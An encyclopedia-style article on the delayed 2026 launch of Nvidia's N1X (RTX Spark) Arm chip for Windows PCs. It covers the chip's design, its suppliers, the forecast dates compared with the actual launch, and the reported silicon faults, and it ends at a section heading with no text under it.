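# The delays of Nvidia's N1X Arm PC chip before its 2026 launch

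## The chip, its makers and the steps from design to sale

The N1X is an Arm-based processor for Windows PCs. The American chip designer Nvidia developed it with MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone chips. Leaks and press reports had pointed to a launch in 2025, but Nvidia did not announce the chip until 1 June 2026, under the brand name RTX Spark. The first laptops went on sale on 16 October 2026. *Pre-orders are live on Nvidia RTX Spark devices* (Roach, 2026) gave that date for shipping, and Windows Central's *RTX Spark laptops are officially here* then reported that a retailer was selling them. Nvidia has not publicly explained in detail why the chip launched later than the early reports had suggested.

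Nvidia had tried this market once before, more than a decade ago, when its Tegra 3 chip powered Microsoft's Surface RT tablet. ServeTheHome's *NVIDA Introduces RTX Spark* (2026) calls that effort a flop. Timm points out in *RTX Spark (N1X) im Test* that, until the N1X, anyone who wanted an Nvidia graphics processor in a Windows machine had to pair it with an Intel or AMD processor.

### What the chip contains

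The N1X is a system-on-chip (SoC), which combines the processor, graphics and supporting circuits in one package. The package contains two pieces of silicon, called dies. One holds the general-purpose processor (CPU) and the circuits that control the memory. The other holds the graphics processor (GPU), which uses Blackwell, the Nvidia architecture also used in many AI data centers.

The full version has 20 CPU cores and a GPU with 6,144 CUDA cores, Nvidia's name for its small arithmetic units. The company's RTX 5070 desktop graphics card has the same number. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Officially Enters PC Market* (2026) lists the CPU cores as ten fast Cortex-X925s and ten power-saving Cortex-A725s, with a top speed of 4.1 GHz. Memory ranges from 24 to 128 GB. A cut-down N1X, for laptops only, has 18 CPU cores, 5,120 CUDA cores and at most 32 GB of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's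 RTX Spark N1X launches in October for laptops and desktops*. Nvidia advertises "1 petaflop" of AI performance, or a million billion operations a second. According to a Microsoft footnote, this is a theoretical figure for 4-bit arithmetic that relies on a feature for skipping zeros. It is therefore a poor guide to how fast ordinary programs run.

The N1X's CPU and GPU share the same memory. In most laptops with Nvidia graphics, the GPU has its own memory, and the system has to copy data there before the GPU can work on it. Microsoft's *Surface Laptop Ultra* page describes the shared design, called unified memory, as one pool for processor, graphics and AI acceleration. Its main benefit is that the GPU can use more memory. A language model with 120 billion parameters, the example NVIDIA (2026) used in its announcement, fills about 60 GB at four bits per parameter. That is too much for an RTX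 5070, which has 12 GB, but it fits easily in an N1X machine with 128 GB. The drawback is slower memory. In slides about the GB10, a nearly identical chip, NVIDIA (2025) put the raw memory bandwidth at about 301 GB per second, less than half of the RTX 5070's 672, and the CPU uses some of that bandwidth too.

"Arm" refers to an instruction set, the list of elementary commands that a processor can execute. Intel's and AMD's PC processors use a different one, x86, and decades of Windows software exist only as x86 commands. Windows on Arm, Microsoft's version of Windows for Arm processors, runs x86 programs by emulation. A component called Prism translates their commands for the Arm chip, which slows them somewhat. Software makers can avoid this slowdown by rebuilding a program for Arm, or by rebuilding only the parts where speed matters and leaving the rest as x86 code. NVIDIA's *Port Your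 Windows Application to RTX Spark* describes the second option for developers.

Prism cannot, however, emulate drivers that run in the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system. Drivers are the software through which Windows controls hardware, and many of them run there. Developers have to rebuild each of these kernel drivers for Arm, and HotHardware notes that they must also rebuild programs that depend on them, such as strict anti-cheat software in games.

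### Who supplies what

MediaTek contributed more to the chip than the branding suggests. According to heise online's *Nvidia publishes details of the powerful GB10 combination processor*, MediaTek developed the GB10's CPU die on commission, combining its own circuits with twenty cores from Arm, the British company that licenses processor designs, and a connecting link from Nvidia. For RTX Spark, MediaTek says it contributed the CPU and its cache, the memory controller, power management and wireless, and adapted the design to the factory's process.

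The cores in the GB10 are off-the-shelf Arm designs, as ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Outlines GB10 SoC Architecture at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) confirmed, and HotHardware names the same models for RTX Spark. They differ from the cores in Nvidia's Grace server processors, although Nvidia calls this processor a "Grace CPU" too. Nvidia also speaks of a custom design, which is fair only for the arrangement of the parts.

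The GPU die and the link between the dies are Nvidia's own. The link carries about 600 GB per second, counting both directions. The memory controller is on MediaTek's die, so everything the GPU reads from memory passes through MediaTek's circuits. ServeTheHome noted that Nvidia therefore had to rely on MediaTek for a fast, dependable memory system. MediaTek had to build Nvidia's display controller and link into its own die, and neither company could test the whole chip without the other.

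TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the silicon on a 3 nm process. (The number is a label for a generation of manufacturing technology; a smaller one means a newer generation.) In August 2025, Nvidia's slides for Hot Chips, an engineering conference, listed both dies of the GB10 under TSMC 3 nm, which nobody had confirmed before, according to HWCooling's *GB10 or N1X?*. TechInsights' *Technical Report* (2026), based on a teardown, identifies the CPU die's process as N3E, one of TSMC's 3 nm variants. For the N1X itself, TrendForce cites the broadcaster CNBC for 3 nm production in Taiwan. Some reports in 2025 wrongly put the chip on a 4 nm process, an easy mistake because Nvidia's other Blackwell chips use one. A TSMC packaging method called CoWoS-R joins the two dies; TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Advanced Packaging (Chiplet) Analysis* (2025) identified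 it in the GB10.

Microsoft supplies Windows and also sells a laptop, the Surface Laptop Ultra. Its *Introducing a powerful new chapter for Windows PCs* (2026) lists Windows work specific to this chip. Microsoft adapted the scheduler, which decides what runs on which core, to spread work over all 20 cores. It also worked with Nvidia on power and heat management, raised the limit on how much of the shared memory the GPU may use, and tuned Prism.

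The other PC makers in the first group are ASUS, Dell, HP, Lenovo and MSI, with Acer and Gigabyte to follow. They provide the circuit board, cooling, battery, screen and case. The laptops that Nvidia showed in June looked so alike that ServeTheHome suspected Nvidia of dictating their designs, as it had with the GB10 machines. CNBC counted more than 30 laptop models and 10 desktops in the initial rollout.

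### The names

| Name | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| N1X | Codename of the faster chip for Windows PCs; an official product name since September 2026 |
| N1 | Codename of a smaller chip for cheaper laptops |
| RTX Spark | The brand under which Nvidia announced the N1X in June 2026 |
| GB10 | The closely related or identical chip in the DGX Spark |
| DGX Spark | Nvidia's small Linux desktop computer for AI developers, on sale since October 2025; first shown as Project DIGITS |

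Most of what outsiders know about the N1 comes from documents from 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's long-awaited N1/N1X SoC specs leak ahead of Computex launch* uses them to describe a chip with 10 or 12 CPU cores, up to 2,560 graphics cores and at most 64 GB of memory. Nvidia's public roadmap includes a smaller Spark chip with about 40% of the N1X's AI performance.

Shortly before the DGX Spark went on sale, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, added to the confusion by saying that a new Arm product called N1 would go into it. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Confirms That the DGX Spark Processor, Aka GB10 “Grace Blackwell” Superchip* quotes his remarks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Huang says upcoming DGX Spark systems are powered by N1* took them as confirmation that the GB10 and the N1 chips are identical. But the DGX Spark has 20 CPU cores, the number given for the N1X in the leaks, so Huang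 was probably using "N1" for the whole family.

It is unclear whether the N1X and the GB10 are the same chip. In June 2026 ServeTheHome could not tell if the N1X was a distinct chip or a relabeled GB10. HotHardware called the two fundamentally similar but described the PC versions as tuned for lower power, between 45 and 80 watts. Nvidia rates the GB10 at 140 watts. This matters for the history of the delay because a GB10 that worked in 2025 is good evidence about the N1X only to the extent that the chips are the same. It is not evidence that the N1X worked with Windows, since GB10 machines cannot run Windows.

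### From a finished design to a laptop in a shop

Engineers look for mistakes long before manufacturing begins, because mistakes are cheapest to correct then. Nvidia's slides on the GB10 describe heavy use of simulation, including models of the chip detailed enough to check both companies' hardware, firmware and software together before any silicon existed. This phase ends with tape-out, when the finished design goes to the manufacturer. TSMC then makes a set of masks, the stencils used to project the circuit pattern onto silicon wafers, and processes the first wafers, which takes months.

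The GB10's CPU die is marked "28AUG2024", which TechInsights records but does not explain. The marking could plausibly be the date MediaTek finished the layout. If so, the die was ready for the factory more than a year before the DGX Spark went on sale and more than two years before the N1X laptops did.

When the first chips come back, engineers test them and nearly always find faults. A known fault in a manufactured chip is called an erratum. Chips routinely go on sale with a list of errata, because many are harmless or easy to avoid. For a more serious fault, there may be a firmware fix, which loads as software and leaves the silicon unchanged. Otherwise, the designers need a respin, a corrected version of the silicon that requires new masks and another round of testing. The GB10 apparently did not need a respin. ServeTheHome, reporting from Nvidia's talk, wrote that the chip worked in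 its first version, known as A0.

Volume production starts once the designers accept a version of the chip. They can order wafers earlier to save time, but may have to scrap them if the chip needs a respin.

Much of the remaining work can start before these steps are finished. PC makers can settle a laptop's size, screen and board layout from the chip's specification, then build prototypes around early samples. Nvidia can write drivers using a simulation of the chip and improve them on the first real chips. Application developers can start even earlier. Nvidia told them to port their programs on existing Windows on Arm computers before RTX Spark hardware was available, and to leave only the final check for the new hardware. Microsoft can adapt Windows during the same months.

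Other steps have a fixed order. PC makers can finish tuning cooling and battery life only with silicon that behaves like the chip on sale. The Windows image, the copy of the operating system that a PC maker installs at the factory, needs a version of Windows that supports the chip and drivers that are ready to ship. Regulators have to approve the finished product, and Microsoft made the sale of its Surface laptop conditional on that approval. Only then can the makers deliver to shops. These last steps can run close to the sale date. In September 2026, a month before launch, Microsoft was measuring the battery life of preproduction laptops with preproduction software. Companies often take their advertised figures from such units, so this is not a sign of trouble, but it shows how little spare time there was before launch.

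Several parts of the work proceed in parallel and come together only near the end, so the slowest part sets the launch date. If a respin adds three months but Windows is running four months late, the respin does not delay the launch. Reports of faults in the N1X's silicon and of late Windows work could therefore both be accurate even if only one of these problems held up the launch, and outsiders cannot tell which from the missed date alone.

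### Why the dates cluster around two trade shows

Most of the N1X's expected launch dates were the dates of trade shows. Computex takes place in Taipei, usually around the start of June, close to many of the companies that design and build the world's laptops. ServeTheHome describes it as traditionally the PC industry's biggest show of the year and a frequent venue for processor announcements. CES, a broader consumer electronics show, takes place in Las Vegas in early January.

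PC makers plan launches around Computex and CES because press and retail buyers attend. The timing also helps sales, since a laptop shown at Computex can be in shops for the start of the school year or the holidays, and one shown at CES can arrive in spring. A chip company also wants its partners' machines on display alongside its own announcement, so all of them need something to show in the same week. If they miss that week, the next show of similar importance is five to seven months away, so a problem that takes six weeks to solve can delay a public launch by half a year.

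Companies can announce products outside trade shows, and they can announce them at a show before they are ready to sell. At Computex 2026, Nvidia had several closed RTX Spark laptops on stage but gave no benchmarks or prices. The laptops went on sale four and a half months later.

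## The dates that slipped, from 2025 to October 2026

The N1X went on sale about a year later than most early reports suggested. Nvidia never publicly gave a 2025 date. Nearly every date that slipped came from unnamed people close to the companies or their suppliers, and journalists repeated the dates from one another. The closest thing to an on-the-record date was a remark by Michael Dell in 2024.

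### The first reports, 2023 and 2024

Reuters first reported in October 2023 that Nvidia had begun designing processors that would run Windows and use Arm technology, citing two people familiar with the matter. One of them said that sales could start as soon as 2025. The South China Morning Post ran the Reuters text as *Nvidia to sell Arm-based chips for Windows PC as soon as 2025*. Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Take on Intel With Arm-Based PC Chips, Reuters Says* (2023) gave the same date, also citing unnamed people, and noted that Nvidia declined to comment.

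"As soon as 2025" was an earliest date, and the sources gave it when design work had just begun. That qualification had disappeared by January 2026, when Windows Central's *NVIDIA-powered Windows on Arm laptops may finally be launching in 2026* (2026) described the laptops as originally due in 2025.

In May 2024, Bloomberg interviewed Michael Dell, the head of Dell, and Jensen Huang together at Dell's conference in Las Vegas. The interviewer asked Huang whether Nvidia had a place in the AI PC market, but Dell answered instead, "Come back next year." Huang added, "Exactly", according to Tom's Guide's *Dell and Nvidia teaming up on AI PCs?*. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO says Dell partnership is key* reported that Huang would not say whether Nvidia would make a CPU for PCs.

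A week later the TechPowerUp editor btarunr, in *NVIDIA's Arm-based AI PC Processor Could Leverage Arm Cortex X5 CPU Cores*, treated the exchange as confirmation of the chip and of a 2025 launch. That was a lot to infer from four words, since neither man mentioned a processor and "next year" could have meant an announcement as easily as a sale. But Dell's company was a likely customer for the chip and later sold RTX Spark laptops, so he was in a much better position to know than most people who made predictions. In the autumn of 2024 the Taiwanese trade newspaper DigiTimes also expected the chip in 2025, according to AleksandarK, in *New Arm CPUs from NVIDIA Coming in 2025*.

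In January 2025, Nvidia showed the GB10 at CES inside Project DIGITS, later renamed DGX Spark. The next day, Huang said that MediaTek would be free to sell the CPU the two companies had designed and that Nvidia had further plans for it, which he did not disclose, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO says company has plans for desktop chip designed with MediaTek* (2025).

### Computex 2025, where the chip did not appear

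By spring 2025, most reports distinguished between an unveiling at Computex in May and a later start of sales. heise online's *Nvidia and Mediatek could show PC processors at Computex* noted that Huang and MediaTek's chief executive, Rick Tsai, would give keynotes on consecutive days, 19 and 20 May. Heise thought an unveiling was possible, but it had heard rumors of technical problems and warned that the machines might slip to 2026 in the worst case. It also cited a DigiTimes report that MediaTek had booked an unusually large amount of chip-packaging capacity around the turn of the year. If that capacity was for the N1X, which heise could not establish, MediaTek was preparing for large volumes well before Computex.

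These warnings came from fewer independent sources than there were articles. TrendForce's *NVIDIA, MediaTek to Debut Joint PC Chips at Computex 2025* (2025) relied on Tom's Hardware, which relied on heise and the German site ComputerBase. Heise cited rumors of its own and SemiAccurate, a technology news site that sells its more detailed reporting to subscribers. TweakTown's *NVIDIA x MediaTek's next-gen N1X AI PC processor rumored for Computex 2025* repeated the expectation of an unveiling and gave CES 2026 as the likely launch.

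DigiTimes was more pessimistic about volume. On 13 May, Liu and Li (2025), in *Nvidia, MediaTek gear up for Computex debut of AI PC chips*, expected a debut at Computex but no mass rollout until late 2026. In *Nvidia and Mediatek's AI CPU may not see mass rollout*, Warwick adds from the same report that production was already ramping up, but insiders did not expect "meaningful shipment volumes" before the second half of 2026. A separate DigiTimes report said tariffs and inflation had already pushed a consumer version, called N1C, into 2026.

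Huang did not present the chip in his keynote. *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025* (2025), a transcript with a summary, lists the GeForce RTX 50 graphics cards, the DGX Spark, the larger DGX Station and a technology for linking chips. Samuel Willetts, who was in the audience, wrote in Club386's *Nvidia reportedly won't launch N1X SoC this year* (2025) that he had expected the keynote to include the Arm processor.

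Bryan Ma, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, wrote in *Where Were AI PCs at Computex 2025?* (2025) that MediaTek mentioned only a chip for Chromebooks, while Huang steered his comments on AI PCs toward GeForce graphics and the DGX Spark. Ma had also waited in vain for confirmation of an Nvidia PC chip at Computex 2024. Since Nvidia had not promised to show the chip at either event, its absence in 2025 does not prove that the company had changed its plans. Stronger evidence of a postponement came two months later.

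### The two reports of July 2025

On 14 July, SemiAccurate's founder, Charlie Demerjian, reported a new problem with the chip in *Nvidia's CPU dreams hit another delay*. According to the article, an earlier fault had pushed the site's launch forecast to early 2026 and then to later that year. The forecast returned to early 2026 after Nvidia fixed that fault without a respin, but the new problem pushed it back again. SemiAccurate gave the new date only to subscribers, but Club386 reported it as the later part of 2026.

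A week later, on 21 July, DigiTimes reported that Nvidia and MediaTek had postponed the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In *Nvidia and MediaTek delay AI PC launch to 2026*, Chen and Wang cited supply-chain sources who blamed delays in Microsoft's plans for Windows, Nvidia's continuing revisions of the chip, and a weak market.

A fuller version followed in the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, which TrendForce's *NVIDIA and MediaTek Reportedly Delay N1X Processor Launch* (2025) summarized on 23 July. According to this account, the original plan was to launch in the second half of 2025. It described the causes as follows:

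- Microsoft had meant to release a new generation of Windows on Arm together with the N1X, but development was slow and the release was still several quarters away.
- Buyers had taken to Windows on Arm less than the industry had hoped. They remained cautious about AI PCs, and machines with Intel and AMD processors still dominated the market.
- Nvidia was still revising the design and was evaluating a new version of the N1X.

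The account also described the N1X as a modified GB10 for business machines, with the N1C for consumers, and said more details would probably come at CES 2026.

This is the most complete early explanation of the delay, but the two reports are probably not independent. The Commercial Times report appeared within two days of DigiTimes' and gave the same new date and the same three causes, so one may well be based on the other, or both on the same sources. Supply-chain sources such as laptop assemblers and parts suppliers learn quickly when a customer moves its orders, but they usually hear only secondhand why Microsoft is late or what Nvidia is changing in its silicon.

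Two details in the report are further reasons for caution. Commercial Times said the N1X used TSMC's N3B process, but the GB10's CPU die uses N3E, so the newspaper was wrong if the two chips share that die. The new date, the first quarter of 2026, was also optimistic given what else the report said. That quarter began less than six months after the report, which left little time for a Windows release that was several quarters away, let alone a new version of the chip.

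SemiAccurate's *Nvidia Pulls A PR Stunt For The GB10/N1X 'Release'*, published on 10 October 2025, predicted a later release, at Computex 2026 instead of shortly after CES. It blamed two errors in the chip and one further problem, which it described only to subscribers.

### CES 2026 and the months after it

Reports from the previous summer had made CES, in early January 2026, the obvious place to look for the N1X, but expectations had fallen by the time the show opened. 3DTested's *Nvidia's elusive N1X SoC leaks out again* (2026), a copy of a Tom's Hardware article, said the chips were absent "as expected" and took the lack of news as a sign that Nvidia had scaled back its ambitions. In *CES 2026* (2026), the analyst firm CCS Insight wrote that Nvidia and MediaTek would put pressure on Intel that year "if they launch mainstream Arm chipsets for PCs".

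Nvidia devoted its keynote to products other than the N1X. In its summary, Nvidia (2026) listed Rubin, its next AI platform for data centers, along with open AI models for health care and robotics and software for self-driving cars. For PC users, it announced DLSS 4.5, an update to its software for improving game graphics. Tom's Hardware's *CES 2026 Day 0* (2026) noted Nvidia's earlier announcement that it would show no new GPUs. Gizmodo's *It's time for Nvidia to prove it can do more* (2026) said the company had little to say at the show, but cited a DigiTimes report that a notebook chip could come early in the year.

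In January, DigiTimes was still predicting that N1X laptops for consumers would arrive in the first quarter. Its forecast, which Windows Central quoted in translation, put three other versions in the second quarter and a successor series, the N2, in the third quarter of 2027. Chen's article in the English edition, *Nvidia targets 2026 launch for Windows on Arm notebook*, gave only the year in its headline.

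Huang spoke about the chip to Taiwanese media early in 2026, at the year-end party of Nvidia's Taiwan office. He said that it would combine low power consumption with excellent performance, and confirmed that MediaTek was the partner. HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Tips Hand On N1 AI PC Chip Plans* reports no launch date from him, and its expectation of a launch in the first half of the year came from earlier reports. His remarks made it unlikely that Nvidia had dropped the project, which some had suspected after CES.

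In February the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with Nvidia's supply chain, reported that Dell and Lenovo were working on PC models and that the first could launch in the first half of the year (quoted in 3DTested, *Nvidia's N1/N1X chips leak once again*, 2026). The first quarter passed without a launch.

### The announcement and the sale

On 30 May 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the first Windows computers with an Nvidia chip as their main processor would appear the following week. Nvidia announced RTX Spark in Taipei on 1 June, promising laptops and compact desktops "this fall" without naming a month.

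Nvidia then narrowed the date at IFA, the consumer electronics show in Berlin, saying that the first laptops would ship in October, with the exact date depending on the maker. Windows Central's *NVIDIA confirms RTX Spark configurations and availability* reported this on 3 September. Pre-orders opened on 7 October, when Hunt (2026), in *Planning to buy an RTX Spark laptop?*, listed models from Microsoft, ASUS, MSI, HP and Dell. Sales began on 16 October. On 19 October, Gibson (2026), in *OEMs roll out Nvidia RTC Spark laptops*, relayed Nvidia's announcement that laptops were available from six makers, those five and Lenovo.

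### Which forecasts came true

The table covers dates that people outside Nvidia reported or hinted at. It uses 1 June 2026 as the announcement date and 16 October 2026 as the start of sales.

| Date made | Source | Date predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Reuters and Bloomberg, unnamed sources | On sale as soon as 2025 | Not on sale until October 2026 |
| May 2024 | Michael Dell, in an interview | "Next year" | No Windows chip announced in 2025 |
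| Autumn 2024 | DigiTimes, relayed by AleksandarK | 2025 | Wrong |
| 13 May 2025 | DigiTimes, by Liu and Li | Debut at Computex 2025; large volumes only in the second half of 2026 | Debut wrong; sales did start in the second half of 2026 |
| 14 July 2025 | SemiAccurate, by Demerjian | Later part of 2026, according to Club386 | Right |
| 21 July 2025 | DigiTimes, by Chen and Wang | First quarter of 2026 | Wrong by six and a half months or more |
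| 10 October 2025 | SemiAccurate | Computex 2026 | Right for the announcement; sales started four and a half months later |
| January 2026 | DigiTimes, quoted by Windows Central | First quarter of 2026 | Wrong |
| February 2026 | Wall Street Journal, quoted by 3DTested | First PCs possibly in the first half of 2026 | Announced in that period, but not on sale |
| 30 May 2026 | Axios | Debut the following week | Right |

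On 13 May 2025, some 17 months before the laptops went on sale, DigiTimes cited sources who correctly predicted the half-year for volume shipments. The newspaper's later forecasts were less accurate, but they do not strictly contradict the May one, since a company can launch a chip in small numbers in the first quarter and ship it in volume only after the summer.

SemiAccurate has the best record from July 2025 onward because it correctly predicted a later launch than DigiTimes did. However, its forecast had already moved several times within 2026, and a source that revises its date this often has a good chance of being right at some point. The correct date is also only weak evidence for the site's claim that faults in the silicon caused the delay, since late Windows work could have led to the same date.

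### The dates that Nvidia promised

Nvidia's own record looks quite different, because the only dates it missed were for the DGX Spark.

| Date made | Product | Date promised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Project DIGITS, later DGX Spark | May 2025 | On sale in October 2025, about five months late |
| May 2025 | DGX Spark | A "few weeks" | On sale about five months later |
| June 2026 | RTX Spark | Fall 2026 | Laptops on sale on 16 October 2026 |
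| September 2026 | RTX Spark laptops | October 2026 | Kept |

Nvidia gave the May 2025 date for Project DIGITS in the press release announcing the computer. The "few weeks" timeframe comes from *NVIDIA CEO Envisions AI Infrastructure Industry Worth 'Trillions of Dollars'* (Caulfield, 2025), Nvidia's account of the Computex 2025 keynote.

The N1X was late by the dates that outsiders reported, though it met those that Nvidia announced. Meeting them is little evidence of how the project went, because Nvidia gave no date until June 2026. By then its partners already had laptops to show, and it could judge the remaining work much better than in 2025. Nvidia and its partners probably did aim for 2025 at some stage. The reports of a 2025 plan are anonymous, but they are numerous, and they fit both Michael Dell's remark and SemiAccurate's later claim that Dell had counted on volume production in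 June 2025.

### What Huang said about "full production"

The delay would be much longer if SemiAccurate's account of an earlier Nvidia promise is right. According to the site, Huang said during Computex 2024 that the devices were in "full production". SemiAccurate added about five months for manufacturing on a 3 nm process and concluded that the chips should have been on shelves in late 2024 or early 2025.

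The quotation is real, but the date appears to be wrong. *'Accelerate Everything,' NVIDIA CEO Says Ahead of COMPUTEX*, Caulfield's account of the June 2024 keynote for Nvidia, applies the phrase "full production" to the company's accelerated platforms in general, from data centers to "AI PCs and consumer devices" with RTX features. Those PCs were laptops with Nvidia graphics, and the company counted more than 200 of them. The account mentions neither the GB10, which Nvidia unveiled seven months later, nor an Arm processor for Windows.

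At CES in January 2025, Huang said of the GB10, "This little thing here is in full production," and added that he expected the computer around May. The quotation comes from Awesome Capital's *Top 3 takeaways from Nvidia's CES 2025* (2025), a blog post that appears to reproduce a news article. At Computex in May 2025, Nvidia again described the DGX Spark as in full production, according to Caulfield (2025).

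The August 2024 marking on the GB10's CPU die also fits the later date. If it shows when the layout was finished, the chip could not have been in volume production in June 2024.

Both statements about the GB10 concerned a Linux desktop. Demerjian still applied the phrase to the N1 and N1X, which is consistent with SemiAccurate's view that the N1X and GB10 are the same chip. Even if they are, neither statement covered Windows or laptops. Even the desktop, the DGX Spark, did not go on sale until nine months after Huang first used the phrase. He may have meant that TSMC was producing wafers in quantity, which can happen long before a finished computer is ready.

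### How long the delay was

The length of the delay depends on the starting point. Much of the press expected the chip at Huang's Computex keynote on 19 May 2025, about twelve and a half months before Nvidia announced it on 1 June 2026. The gap is slightly longer than a year because Computex 2025 took place a week or two earlier than usual, as IDC noted. Measured from CES 2026, the announcement was about five months late, but by then few people still expected to see the chip there.

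The date of sale matters more to buyers. TrendForce reported that the original plan was for the second half of 2025, which would make laptops sold on 16 October 2026 between nine and a half and fifteen and a half months late. If the target was the third quarter, the delay would be at least twelve and a half months. SemiAccurate wrote that PC makers had built their fall 2025 lineup around the chip, which would put the delay at about a year.

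Nvidia had said "fall" from the start and kept to it, so the 137 days (about four and a half months) between announcement and sale were not a delay in the same sense. Because of that gap, a forecast could be right about the launch and still be months too early for anyone who wanted to buy a laptop.

In October 2025, SemiAccurate put the delay at about 18 months, roughly the time from the end of 2024 to Computex 2026. The late-2024 starting point comes from the misdated "full production" statement. About a year is a better estimate for both the announcement and the start of sales.

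## The reported faults in the silicon and how such faults are fixed

SemiAccurate is the main public source for the claim that faults in the chip delayed the N1X. Its founder, Demerjian, wrote five articles about the faults between April 2025 and May 2026, but only the first few paragraphs of each are free to read. The German site heise online reported one specific fault from its own source, so its report is the best available check on SemiAccurate's claims. Nvidia has not confirmed any of the faults.

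### SemiAccurate's five reports

The first report, Demerjian's *Upcoming Nvidia chip delayed due to major problems*, appeared on 21 April 2025. He wrote that a serious problem had already delayed a coming Nvidia chip by months and that no fix was in sight. He did not name the chip or the fault in the part of the article that is free to read. He thought Nvidia was almost certainly responsible, though he allowed "a slim window of doubt", and said the company was blaming its partners and Microsoft.

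A week later, on 28 April, Demerjian reported "another painful silicon problem" and said the trouble affected more devices than he had first thought. He offered subscribers a technical reason for the length of the delay, but again did not name the chip in public. SemiAccurate's N1X tag page lists neither April article, perhaps because tagging them would have revealed the chip to non-subscribers. The connection to the N1X comes from his July article, which is subtitled "Part 3" and refers back to the first problem.

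In that article, published on 14 July, Demerjian reported a new problem after Nvidia had fixed the first without a respin. He wrote that several sources had confirmed the new problem, but the free part of the article does not describe it, attribute it to the silicon or mention a respin for it. It also does not explain what happened to the second silicon problem from April.

SemiAccurate's article of 10 October was the harshest. It blamed the latest delay on two errors and one further problem, and described a long list of "show-stopping errata", a chip that could not run Windows stably, and PC makers who were balking at it. Demerjian also mentioned a "Microsoft forced delay" that had given Nvidia more time. In April he had called Nvidia's complaints about Microsoft false, but by October he evidently accepted that Microsoft had caused part of the delay.

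No faulty parts were identified in the free text until 31 May 2026, when Demerjian (2026), in *Nvidia Finally ‘Launches’ N1X/GB10 At Computex*, listed "display controller woes" and "power delivery problems" among the things his site had covered. He did not say which earlier article covered each problem, or whether Nvidia had fixed either.

The public reports are not detailed enough even to show how many faults there were. The two errors reported in October may include the problem reported in July, or both may be new.

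### Where "critical hardware defects" came from

Many articles from July 2025 said that the N1X had "critical hardware defects" and needed a respin, and some credited this to SemiAccurate. The free part of SemiAccurate's July report contains neither claim. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's new consumer desktop PC chip reportedly delayed well into 2026* attributes both to @Jukanlosreve, an account on X, and warns that the account may have been repeating SemiAccurate. That warning was reasonable because the account does pass on other people's reporting. For example, Tom's Guide's *Nvidia N1X CPU delayed once again* cited it for the DigiTimes report about the delay.

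Tom's Hardware may have added to the confusion, however. Its opening paragraph cites SemiAccurate for the delay and gives the phrase in the next sentence, but the article mentions the X account only several paragraphs later. A hurried reader would credit SemiAccurate with both, as ChannelNews' *Nvidia’s ARM CPU for Consumer PCs Delayed to Late 2026* did.

Other outlets disagreed about how certain the respin was. Maruccia's article, *Nvidia's Arm CPU dream hits a hardware wall, debut pushed to 2026*, and TechPowerUp both cited SemiAccurate's sources as saying that the problem "may require" a change to the silicon. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia N1X ARM CPU is reportedly delayed until late 2026* omitted the "may", and TweakTown's *NVIDIA N1X AI PC processor hits new roadblock* put "mods to silicon required" in its headline. The cautious wording could come from SemiAccurate's subscriber text, which some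 of these journalists may have read. If so, SemiAccurate reported a possible respin in July 2025. Together, these articles count as one source, or two if the X account had its own information.

Coverage of the DigiTimes report also made its claim stronger. Windows Central's *Microsoft’s not the only reason NVIDIA’s Arm chips are delayed* quotes the report's phrase "ongoing chip revisions at Nvidia" and then describes the revisions as a required redesign, although a revision can be much smaller than a redesign.

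### The display controller

The GPU draws each image into memory. The display controller then reads it out, usually 60 times a second or more, and sends the pixels to the screen with the exact timing the screen requires, which differs for each combination of resolution and refresh rate. Because the controller does no drawing or calculating, a chip with a broken one can still run programs and AI models.

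After Computex 2025, heise online's *Computex research* (2025) reported that the GB10's display controller could apparently output only one resolution, which monitors don't normally use. The report relied on a single source, whom heise called well informed. Its reporters also saw many DGX Sparks on display at Nvidia's exhibit in Taipei, but none running in the demonstration area. One of Nvidia's partners had begun to compare the machine to network storage, which people use from another computer without attaching a monitor. Heise took this as a hint about the fault, but it is weak evidence, since many developers do use such machines remotely.

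In a laptop, the same fault would be much more serious. The built-in screen has a fixed number of pixels, so the controller would work properly only with a panel made to match the one resolution it supports. Most external monitors would show a garbled picture or none. Scaling the image in software would not help, because the signal reaching the screen would still have the wrong timing.

According to HWCooling, the Nvidia display block in MediaTek's die processes the image and passes it to MediaTek's circuits, which generate the DisplayPort and HDMI signals. The error could have been in either company's part or in the connection between them. A repair in silicon would have required new masks for MediaTek's die, but Nvidia's GPU die could have stayed the same.

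In August 2025, heise online reported that fixing the fault in the first version of the chip had required new masks and taken several months, and that the corrected version was reportedly complete. It also mentioned a problem in the CPU cores that engineers had solved without new masks.

Heise and SemiAccurate therefore report the same kinds of faults but may disagree about how Nvidia fixed them. If the first problem in SemiAccurate's reports was the one in the CPU cores, both say that Nvidia fixed it without new silicon. If it was the display controller, they contradict each other. In his 2026 list, Demerjian put the display controller first, ahead of the quarrel with Microsoft that he had reported in April 2025. That slightly suggests a contradiction, though the order of items in a sentence is weak evidence.

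### Power delivery

A processor's cores run at roughly one volt, far less than a laptop's battery or charger supplies. Voltage regulators on the motherboard reduce the voltage, and the chip signals them to adjust it slightly as its workload changes. If the voltage drops when many cores start working at once, the computer can crash or make errors. Engineers can prevent this by setting a higher voltage, but the laptop then runs hotter and its battery empties sooner. Faults in power control can also stop a laptop from sleeping or waking properly. Most of these symptoms look like software faults to a user, so a chip company and an operating-system company might well blame each other for them.

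SemiAccurate's free text does not explain what was wrong with the N1X's power delivery. One possible cause is a design decision that heise described in August 2025. Although the two dies are in one package, each needs its own power supply. Laptop makers therefore have to fit two supplies on the motherboard, each built for the chip's full 80 watts, because either die may need most of the power at a given moment. The resulting 160 watts of capacity adds cost and takes up board space. Makers of the DGX Spark did not have this problem because Nvidia supplied them with finished motherboards.

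Heise described the double supply as expensive and awkward but did not call it a fault. If Demerjian meant this, the "power delivery problem" made laptops harder to build but did not necessarily require a change to the chip.

### Three ways to correct a fault

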